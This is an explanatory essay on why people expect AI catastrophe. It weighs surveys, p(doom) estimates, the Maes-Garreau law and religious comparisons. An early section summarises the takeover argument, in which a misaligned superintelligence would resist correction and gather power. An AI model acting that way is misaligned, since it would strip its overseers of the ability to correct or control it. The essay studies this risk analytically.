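# Why some people expect AI catastrophe: the psychological and cultural explanations, and how to judge them

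## The belief, the people who hold it and the explanations offered

Some people expect an AI catastrophe, meaning that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The worry is older than the technology. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about an "ultraintelligent machine", and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that his hopes for it depended on people still being able to control it.

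Some critics of the belief argue about AI itself, saying that the machines will remain tools or that engineers will fix problems as they come up. Others try to explain why people hold the belief. They say people expect AI catastrophe because they fear death, have a religion or have lost one, long to escape the limits of the body, or gain money and standing from the belief. These explanations are claims about people, so evidence about people can help settle whether any of them is true.

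Any explanation of the belief has to start with the reason believers give for it. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers don't write such a system's goals line by line. They train it, and training favours whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what they wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a warning that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put to AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). While a system is weak, people can notice the mismatch and correct it. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to prevent correction and gather power, because both help with almost any goal, and it might succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most confident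 form of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they add that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a network they have grown rather than designed. Such a system may not need to seize much power. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), that people are already "handing over more and more power to it". And if AI comes to do most AI research, it could improve too fast for anyone to learn from early mistakes.

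AI researchers accept some of these steps more readily than others. In Grace and colleagues' October 2023 survey, 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field. The median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for a sudden, research-driven acceleration is broadly correct. Of eleven traits that advanced systems might have by 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than even odds.

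People also differ in how likely they think a catastrophe is. They often express this as p(doom), the probability they give to AI catastrophe, but they may have different events and periods in mind. Several examples date from September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put extinction at more than 10% within ten years. *Will AI kill us all* reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, another well-known writer on the subject, gave no number but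 spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% and, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, finds that figure absurdly high himself. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

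Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks it probably won't happen. People use the label "AI doomer", often with hostility, for both this person and Yudkowsky, who rejects polite percentages. An explanation of prophets who are certain of the end may fit Yudkowsky but not apply to Hinton at all.

### Members of the public

Three groups hold some form of the belief, and their versions differ enough that one explanation may not fit all of them. The largest group is the general public. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo News. Of these, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would escape human control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay that reports the poll, adds that 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least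 somewhat helpful.

An older YouGov poll, of 1,000 American citizens in April 2023, helps with interpreting such numbers because it asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Forty-six per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, which put AI fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics and climate change. When asked about likelihood, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. The alien figure suggests that some people will call a threat likely simply because a pollster raises it, so the 44% should be discounted somewhat too.

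YouGov also checked whether its earlier questions had influenced the answers. Its first poll on the subject had raised machines overtaking human intelligence, and the "profound risks" cited in an open letter, before asking about extinction. YouGov dropped or moved those questions in the second poll, and the answers hardly changed. Naming a cause did seem to increase concern. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, slightly fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI, even though anyone concerned about the latter should logically be concerned about extinction in general.

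In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without offering a list. It estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. About 17% of Britons had picked AI when YouGov gave them a list to choose from. Rethink Priorities guesses that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but feel silly writing it down. In its earlier survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%.

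At least two findings about public opinion might need explaining. Roughly one adult in ten brings up AI unprompted, and about half of adults in the United States agree, when asked, that it may destroy us. A theory about deep psychological need fits the first finding better than the second, since people with a need that strong ought to raise the subject before a pollster does.

### AI researchers

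AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third survey, reported by Grace and colleagues, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. Each respondent got one of three versions of the main question. The first, and plainest, asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about human inability to control AI causing that outcome, and the third added a limit of 100 years. Half of the respondents answered 5% or more. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% answered at least 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers to the plainest version ranged from 0% to 100%.

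Sixty-eight per cent of these people thought that machines able to outperform humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The fullest account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the plain question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish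 less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication, so they don't show how researchers reacted to the alarms of summer 2026. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though a person can want that without expecting a catastrophe.

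Open questions give a different picture of researchers' views, as they do with the British public. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worries them. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes the answers as "a very different story" from the headlines. According to Portfolio, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In the fourth AI Impacts survey itself, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% and 43% for the two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals. These findings are compatible with the 10% median, because a researcher can put a 10% chance on disaster and still worry more about deepfakes from day to day.

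### The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys

Several researchers think AI Impacts' results depend a good deal on the questions it asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their complaints about the third survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the sample, which left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She suspects that busy senior people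 ignore such invitations while those "keen to have their voices heard" accept. The article also notes that AI Impacts has taken funds from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in the article and later at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her reply on sampling is strong. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Ninety-five per cent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Even if those who left or skipped the question had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so at most roughly a tenth of the sample were committed safety people. The most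 telling evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. She also says, about the funders, that money for this kind of work has been easy to find and that much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias.

Self-selection can badly distort a figure like this when nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The gap has other possible causes, including the two years between the surveys. Bias also need not inflate the fear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

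The objection about wording is stronger. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked the narrower question, about failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%, while those asked the plain question gave 5%, even though the plain question covers everything in the narrower one and more. Wording changes the predicted dates much more. In the fourth survey, respondents put even odds on machines beating humans at every task by 2042, but on the automation of every occupation only by 2098, though the two events sound almost the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that researchers' answers would shift so far, and notes that those who have thought most about the subject give somewhat higher numbers.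 Still, other panels give lower estimates. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues describe, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 3%, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) put it at 0.38%. That study left out disempowerment, which explains some of the difference but perhaps not all.

Grace's best evidence raises another difficulty. If researchers who can barely remember thinking about the subject also say 5%, many of them probably made up the number on the spot. Their answers would then show that they do not rule out catastrophe, but they would hardly be evidence of a settled conviction for a psychologist to explain. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates and admits that it cannot tell how much of the probability concerns literal extinction. It seems safe to say that a large share of AI researchers take AI catastrophe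 seriously as a possibility, but it would be wrong to say that half of them expect it.

### The rationalist and effective altruist communities

Most of the explanations are about the smallest group, the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which overlap in people and ideas. The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, where many of the arguments for expecting AI catastrophe were developed. Effective altruists try to do the most good with given resources, and they fund much of the work on AI risk.

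The available figures come from people in and around these communities who work on the problem. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an older survey of people working on long-term AI issues, the median answers to two questions about existential risk were 20% and 30%. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in existential-risk and AI-safety work estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

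These medians are two or three times the latest one for AI researchers, but they are a poor guide to what the average LessWrong reader or effective altruist donor thinks, because the people who take up such work are those who already find AI catastrophe likely. This selection makes the medians harder to use as evidence of how dangerous AI is, but it also helps explain why the belief is common in the profession. A profession that recruits people because they hold a belief will be full of believers, whatever caused the belief. Even in this group, the median member thinks humanity will more likely than not survive the century.

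### The explanations

Six explanations of the belief recur. Put in a sentence each, they are:

- Wishful thinking: people who hope that superintelligence will save them from death persuade themselves that it is near, and the fear of it arrives together with the hope.
- Religious pattern: the belief retells an old story with AI in the place of God, either the story of apocalypticism, in which the present world will soon end in a decisive event, or that of millenarianism, in which a sudden transformation replaces the present order with a perfect one.
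- Substitute faith: people without religion expect AI catastrophe because it meets needs that religion used to meet.
- Religious belief: some people expect it because their own religion already teaches them that the world will end.
- Transhumanist desire: people who want technology to free humans from ageing, death and other biological limits had talked themselves into superintelligence long before they learned to be afraid of it.
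- Interest or temperament: believers get money, status or company out of the belief, or they are anxious people who would otherwise worry about something else.

Commentators often treat these explanations as one, although some of them conflict. The substitute-faith account applies only to people who expect catastrophe and lack a religion, while the account from religious belief applies only to those who have one. Both could be true of different people, perhaps LessWrong readers for the first and some part of the American public for the second.

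AI researchers favour yet another explanation, which is ignorance. In the 2023 survey 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstanding AI research. That may well be true of some of the public. It sits awkwardly with the same researchers' own median of 5%, and with YouGov's finding that 63% of Americans who often use AI tools were concerned about extinction from AI, against 37% of those who never do. (Using a chatbot is admittedly a long way from understanding the research.)

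### Four questions to put to any of them

An explanation of the belief should identify who holds it and compare the believers with a contrast group of people who are similar in other respects but do not hold it. Without that comparison, a commentator can pick any trait that believers share and call it the cause.

A trait can be common among people who worry about AI catastrophe without explaining why they worry. In an invented community of 1,000 people, 300 worry about AI catastrophe and 700 do not. Eighty per cent of the worried members are atheists, compared with only 20% of people in the country as a whole, so a visitor who interviews the worried members may well conclude that losing faith breeds fear of AI. But 80% of the unworried members are atheists too. The community therefore has 240 worried and 560 unworried atheists, and 60 worried and 140 unworried religious members. Thirty per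 cent of each group worries, so atheism cannot explain the difference between the worried and the unworried.

A defender of the theory could answer that atheism leads to worry only in combination with something else, perhaps a strong fear of death. In that case atheists should still be over-represented among the worried, unless an opposite effect among the religious members cancelled it out exactly. Atheism might instead explain why the community exists or who joins it, since atheists are four times as common inside as outside. Supporting that separate claim would require comparing members with similar people who never joined, and interviews with the worried wouldn't help.

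An explanation should show how the proposed cause produces the belief. Motivated reasoning is judging evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one has a motive to reach. In wishful thinking, a form of motivated reasoning, the motive is a desire that the conclusion be true, so people ordinarily expect what they want. Hardly anyone wants a machine to kill them, so an explanation based on wishful thinking must also show how a hope of rescue becomes an expectation of ruin, and that step needs its own evidence. The comparison with religion is weaker on this point, because a likeness between two stories is not itself a mechanism. Someone must also explain how the likeness arose, for example through a religious upbringing, or through novels and films that borrowed from scripture.

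*What does the account predict that its rivals do not?* One possible rival is always that people heard the argument, or watched what AI systems were doing, and found it convincing. Both this explanation and the psychological accounts predict heavy worry among LessWrong readers, because the arguments are published there, so finding such worry favours neither. Changes over time are more useful. The researchers' median doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. An account based on stable traits, such as religion or temperament, gives no reason to expect a change of that size in fourteen months, while one based on arguments and events does. However, a change in who answered might also explain the increase, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys.

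*If the explanation is true, what does it show about AI?* Commentators usually offer these as debunking explanations, which are meant to remove our reason to accept a belief by showing why people hold it. Such an explanation has force against someone who would have held the belief however AI had turned out, because that person's conviction carries no information about AI. It has much less force against an argument that other people can check for themselves. The question also applies to people who are not worried, since a researcher whose salary depends on building AI has a motive to think it safe. The answer may also differ between groups. If someone showed that American poll respondents fear AI because they expect the Last Judgement, that would not affect the 10% estimate that AI researchers gave in December 2024.

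## Testing wishful thinking against the dates people predict

Wishful thinking is easier to test than most explanations of the belief in AI catastrophe, because it implies something about the dates people predict. On this account, someone badly wants not to die. Medicine can't prevent death, but a machine far more capable than any doctor might, so this person has a motive to believe that such a machine is possible and will arrive in time. Once persuaded, the person thinks about what else the machine could do and, by fairly ordinary reasoning, comes to fear that it could kill everyone.

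Belief that superhuman AI was coming and fear of it appeared together early on. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of the Singularity, a predicted moment when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also asked whether anyone could guide events so that humans survived.

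Wishful thinking doesn't easily explain why someone would expect superintelligence soon if they think it will probably kill them, since an early date gives them no comfort. If the wish to live still shaped their prediction, they should predict later dates as they grew more afraid. The explanation therefore works only if people settled on an early date while they were hopeful and kept it after they became frightened. That is possible, since people often hold on to a belief after losing the motive for it, but it is an extra claim about the order in which their beliefs formed. Predicted dates can test only the first part of the explanation, that the wish to live leads people to expect superintelligence sooner.

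### "The rapture of the nerds"

The charge has had a nickname since the 1990s. Some Protestants expect a Rapture, when Christ will take the faithful up to heaven without their dying. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), the Singularity is dismissed as "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase Shalizi (1999) highlighted in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. MacLeod said in an interview, Velcro City Tourist Board's *Science fiction and politics* (2007), that an Extropian (a member of a transhumanist group) had coined the more familiar version, "the rapture of the nerds", in an article making fun of their own side.

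The attribution to MacLeod still persisted. The novelist Doctorow (2007) credited him with the phrase in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* and called it apt. Doctorow later used it as the title of a novel he wrote with Charlie Stross, and Stross repeated the correction in an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012).

MacLeod was a fairly friendly critic. He supported the general outlook of the World Transhumanist Association, and in his novel the Singularity actually happens. He had two suspicions about the idea. One was that human-equivalent AI is much harder than its enthusiasts suppose, having been twenty years away for as long as he could remember. The other was that its popularity came from a sophisticated millenarianism, which he thought had already had its moment during the dot-com boom. (That was in 2007,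 so he called the end rather early.)

The nickname treats a resemblance to religion and a wish to escape death as one thing, but only the wish implies anything about when people will expect the machine. Damien Broderick, who had written a book about the Singularity in the 1990s, objected to the religious comparison in a comment under Doctorow's column, saying that the idea came from the upward curve of an exponential graph and that nobody expected Jesus to be there. But he also admitted that everything beyond the curve was guesswork mixed with "desperate hope and deep, archaic dreads". Someone who believes the wishful-thinking explanation could accept all of that and still ask whether the hope had influenced how people read the graph.

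### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to live for ever by copying their minds into computers. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that this would happen, and compared the date each gave with the year that person would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, who later described the talk in a book, the years matched for every one of them.

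That would be remarkable evidence if anyone could check it, but Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. The best-known account is Brooks's summary, as quoted by Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine. The summary leaves out the number of people, their names and how close the matches were.

Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, tried to repeat the exercise with predictions of the Singularity. He explained that Maes's colleagues cared about AI in particular because they thought the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop mind-copying immediately, so anyone who lived to see it would be safe for good. Joel Garreau, a journalist who had written about the culture around the Singularity, had noticed the same hope and suggested it extended to other technologies. Kelly named his law after Maes and Garreau: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within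 the Maes-Garreau Point." The point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive.

Kelly's evidence is much weaker than Maes's reportedly was. With a researcher's help, he gathered all the predictions he could find, and about half of them placed the Singularity before the predictor's death. That falls short of "most", and he had to assume that everyone would live to 100 to reach it. The claim has become stronger in the retelling. A participant in the discussion with Doctorow and colleagues quoted a New York Times article in which Kelly says that people who predict a very utopian future "always" expect it before they die.

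Kelly's law also differs from the pattern that Maes reported. Maes said the predicted dates fell right around the end of each person's expected life, whereas Kelly's law requires only that they fall within it. A 25-year-old who expects AI in ten years fits the law without any thought of death. People who invoke the law usually want to point to the suspicious coincidence that Maes described, but Kelly collected evidence about the broader, unremarkable pattern.

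Kelly also points out that many large events were predicted for around 2040, when the baby boomers would be dying. They included the Singularity, the peak of world population and China's economy overtaking America's. This counts against his explanation, because a population peak wouldn't help anyone live for ever. His arithmetic doesn't quite work either, because people born around 1950 with a life expectancy of 80 would reach that age around 2030.

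### Comparing predicted dates with expected deaths

A proper test needs many predictors, chosen without regard to whether they fit the wishful-thinking explanation. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a collection that researchers at Sotala's institute had gathered. It contained 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Both institutes worked on AI risk, so Armstrong and Sotala belonged to the group suspected of wishful thinking, but they published their data.

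Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Sotala estimated each predictor's year of death by assuming they would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older. He then subtracted the year of death from the predicted year of AI. A result of −20 means the person expected AI twenty years before their death, and +20 means twenty years after it. If Maes was right, the results should cluster around zero.

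Two of the most famous predictors fit the law closely, and anyone who began with them would find it hard to doubt. Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass as human in conversation. His assumed year of death is 2028, which gives +1. Vinge, born in 1944, set his limit at 2023, which gives −1.

The rest of the collection doesn't look like them. Sotala posted his first results in the discussion under Armstrong (2012), *AI timeline predictions*. Of the 65 predictions he could use, 31 predicted that AI would arrive within the predictor's lifetime. Some people appeared more than once, so he also counted only each person's earliest prediction, and 19 of the remaining 46 put AI within the predictor's lifetime. In both counts, fewer than half of the predictions had the predictor living to see human-level AI, so even Kelly's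 looser law fails here.

For 37 people he then listed the differences themselves, which fall into these groups:

| Predicted arrival of AI | Number of people |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years before expected death | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 1 to 10 years before | 7 |
| In the year of expected death | 2 |
| 1 to 10 years after | 5 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
| More than 20 years after | 10 |

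The middle value of +2 is weak support for the law, because the values run from 41 years before death to 184 years after it, and only six of the 37 (16%) lie within five years of zero. If the predictions came from a wish to be rescued, many should fall just before death and almost none just after, when AI would arrive too late to help. But seven fall in the ten years before death and five in the ten years after, with two on zero.

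The choice of 80 years as the assumed lifespan matters a good deal for Kelly's version, but less for the cluster near death. If everyone expects to live to 70, as in Maes's comparison, about eight of the 37 predicted dates fall within five years of the predictor's expected death, instead of six. (A few predictors may already have been older than 70.) If everyone expects to live to 100, as Kelly assumed, that number falls to three, but the number who expect AI within their lifetimes rises from 18 to 27, or nearly three-quarters. Kelly's generous assumption could therefore have produced much of his pattern by itself.

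The published paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used 55 predictions. Twelve of them (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, as reported in the section "Nerds Don't Get Raptured".

*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, instead calculates the correlation between a predictor's age and the number of years until they expect AI, using a later version of the same data. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and zero means there is no straight-line relationship. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they died at 80, a 70-year-old would predict ten years and a 30-year-old would predict fifty, giving a correlation of −1. The actual correlation is −0.017, which is negative, as the law implies, but very close to zero.

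This calculation is less decisive than it looks, because a few extreme answers can heavily distort a correlation. One such answer is Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he says in *AI timeline prediction data* he no longer stands by. AI Impacts also allows that some other effect could be masking a real tendency. But extreme answers don't distort the count of predictions near zero, since an answer 200 years away is just one more that isn't near zero, and that count doesn't support the law either.

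### How many matches chance would produce

Of the predicted dates, 22% fall near the moment of the predictor's death. Whether that is a high share depends on how many would fall there if predictors gave no thought to their own deaths.

Imagine five groups of predictors, equal in size, who have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years left to live. In every group, one-fifth expect AI in 10 years, one-fifth in 20, and so on up to 50. The predicted dates are therefore unrelated to the predictors' lifespans. The table shows the difference between the two for each combination.

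| Years left to live | AI in 10 years | AI in 20 | AI in 30 | AI in 40 | AI in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 | +40 |
| 20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 |
| 30 | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| 40 | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| 50 | −40 | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

In five of the 25 combinations, AI arrives exactly when the predictor dies, and in ten more it arrives earlier. So 60% of these people expect to live to see AI, and 20% expect it only at the very end of their lives, although none of them let the wish to live affect the date. Results close to zero are also the most common, because more combinations produce them. This probably also explains the mild clustering in Sotala's list, where 14 values lie within ten years of zero and only seven lie between eleven and twenty years away.

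The invented figures are only a rough baseline for the real ones, because some real predictions are centuries away, which would lower the share of matches expected by chance. A better method would shuffle the actual dates among the predictors many times and count the matches in each shuffle. A commenter asked Sotala for more or less this, but he gave only his impression that the results looked roughly like chance. With only 55 predictions, the underlying share of matches could be anywhere from about 13% to 34%. That range is consistent with a weak tendency, but not with the near-perfect match that Brooks described.

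### Other reasons to expect AI soon

Even if people do expect AI within their lifetimes, the reason may not be a wish to be saved. Kelly himself suggests that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they tend to imagine the part of the future they might see. That would produce the pattern his law describes without anyone longing for immortality.

Another commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people who think AI is near are more likely to make a public prediction. Because of this selection effect, a collection of public predictions will contain too many early dates, whatever the forecasters hope for.

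Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for a rival pattern, the one behind MacLeod's complaint that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The usual explanation is that a forecaster who says twenty years gets credit for working on something important and will probably have moved on before anyone can check. Someone with that habit would predict AI in twenty years at age 35 and again at 60, whereas someone hoping for rescue should expect it sooner as they age and have less time left. The tiny correlation between age and predicted delay fits the habit better, though it would also fit forecasters who were simply following the evidence.

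Part of that paper is wrong, which may lead readers to doubt its lifespan test too. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained judgement or a layperson's deference to experts, but they thought it recorded whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, some people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

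The lifespan test uses only the predicted date and the predictor's age, not that column, so the correction doesn't change the 22% or the combined count of 34 predictions out of 95. Grace's article also reports a smaller problem, which is that several people appear in the data more than once. If the 55 predictions include such repeats, they are less independent than they look, and the uncertainty around the 22% is wider. Sotala's list of 37 avoids this by counting each person once, and it gives a lower share.

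### What the lifespan test leaves open

All of these data concern when people expected AI to arrive, and none show whether they expected it to kill anyone. The law's failure is therefore evidence against one route to the fear, which begins with a wish to live making AI seem near. But we can't use these data to compare people who expect a catastrophe with people who don't.

The tests also looked at a different event. Maes studied predictions of mind-copying, which would save a person directly if it worked, whereas Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions of human-level AI, which would not. AI Impacts makes this point and concludes that the law might still hold for mind-copying or the Singularity. The objection is weaker for the colleagues Maes described, who saw superhuman AI as nearly as good as a cure for death because they expected it to supply one at once. But it has some merit, because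 the collection also includes journalists and computer scientists who may have had no such hope, and it doesn't show who had it. A fair test would ask people whether they want to live indefinitely, then compare the dates given by those who do with the dates given by similar people who don't.

Even people who hope to live to see the Singularity may not need it to arrive by the time they are 80. Kelly hoped that longer lifespans would let him live past it. Broderick pointed out, half joking, that some of the dead might return if they had "the good sense to get their heads frozen". Someone who has arranged to be frozen can wait longer for AI, so a strong wish to live needn't lead them to predict a date within an ordinary lifespan. This makes the wishful-thinking account easier to reconcile with the evidence, but it also makes its prediction much vaguer.

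People may also want AI for reasons unrelated to their own deaths. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* compares the idea of a coming singularity to a long history of hopes for salvation, but says he believes in it anyway because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He is thinking of the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This is openly wishful thinking, but the lifespan test would miss it because the deadline is the collapse of civilisation.

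The data are also old, ending around 2012 and coming mostly from the decade or two before that. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* counts only six predictions from before 1980. In a later survey of researchers, in 2022, AI Impacts didn't ask for ages but did ask how long they had worked in their area. An informal look at the answers also found almost no correlation with predicted dates. There was a slight trend for longer-serving researchers to expect AI later, which is the opposite of what the law predicts.

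Repeating the lifespan test on the alarms of 2026 would teach us little. Almost everyone who predicts catastrophe within three or ten years, young or old, expects it within their own lifetime, so Kelly's law is true of nearly everyone and explains nothing. Most of those under about seventy don't fit Maes's pattern, since they expect AI decades before they would otherwise die.

Recent dates can be checked another way, by how much they shift between surveys. A person's expected year of death hardly changes from one year to the next, so a date tied to it shouldn't change much either. But the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey to 2042 in the next one, though the two surveys didn't reach exactly the same people.

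### Whether hopeful people expect AI sooner

AI Impacts proposed testing for wishful thinking another way, by checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it soon. This test doesn't require knowing anyone's age, and it would detect hopes like that of the man who feared weapons of mass destruction.

The 2023 survey of researchers asked about both hopes and dates. About two-thirds of the respondents were optimists, and the summary in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives 2116 as the group's date for the automation of all occupations, which is beyond the lifetime of almost any researcher now working. But these group totals can't show whether the optimists gave the earlier dates or the later ones. Testing for wishful thinking would require matching each respondent's hopes with their dates.

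Many of those optimists also thought there was some chance of extinction, so the same people do have both hopes and fears, as the wishful-thinking account requires. But people would also have both if they had concluded, without any wishful thinking, that a very powerful technology could turn out very well or very badly.

In recent statements, the link between gloom and early dates is partly arithmetic. A person who gives 70% to catastrophe by a certain year has to give at least 70% to AI capable of causing it by then. Marcus Williams's reported estimate of 70% within three years, barring regulation or a slowdown, is among the gloomiest, and it implies dangerous AI very soon. Because of this overlap, a few more such cases might wrongly seem to prove that dread, not hope, brings the predicted date forward. To avoid this problem, researchers have to ask survey respondents how good or bad human-level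 AI would be if it arrived, and ask separately when they expect it.

The older collection contains one indirect hint of wishful thinking. Armstrong replaced the faulty comparison of experts and non-experts with new figures for Grace's article, sorting the predictors by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. If the people who devote their careers to general AI want it most, then the most hopeful people do give the earliest dates. However, Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse, and the causation could easily run the other way, because someone who thinks general AI is a century off has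 little reason to devote a career to it.

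## Checking the comparison with apocalyptic religion

Calling the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds" compares it with religion, but the comparison can mean several things. Predictions about AI may resemble religious prophecies of the end of the world (likeness). They may descend from those prophecies (descent). Or they may do for believers what religion does for other people (function). Each claim can be true without the others. For example, sharks and dolphins look alike, though neither descends from the other. We can test likeness and descent using texts and history, but testing function requires evidence about believers' religious lives.

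### Geraci's comparison of texts

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known case for a likeness. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) compares early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world with popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson, introducing a later collection of papers on the subject, list 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Corinthians and Revelation among the ancient works.

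Geraci names three main elements: alienation within the world, a desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He also finds that both groups of writers divide the universe into good and bad and rely on some power to guarantee the outcome.

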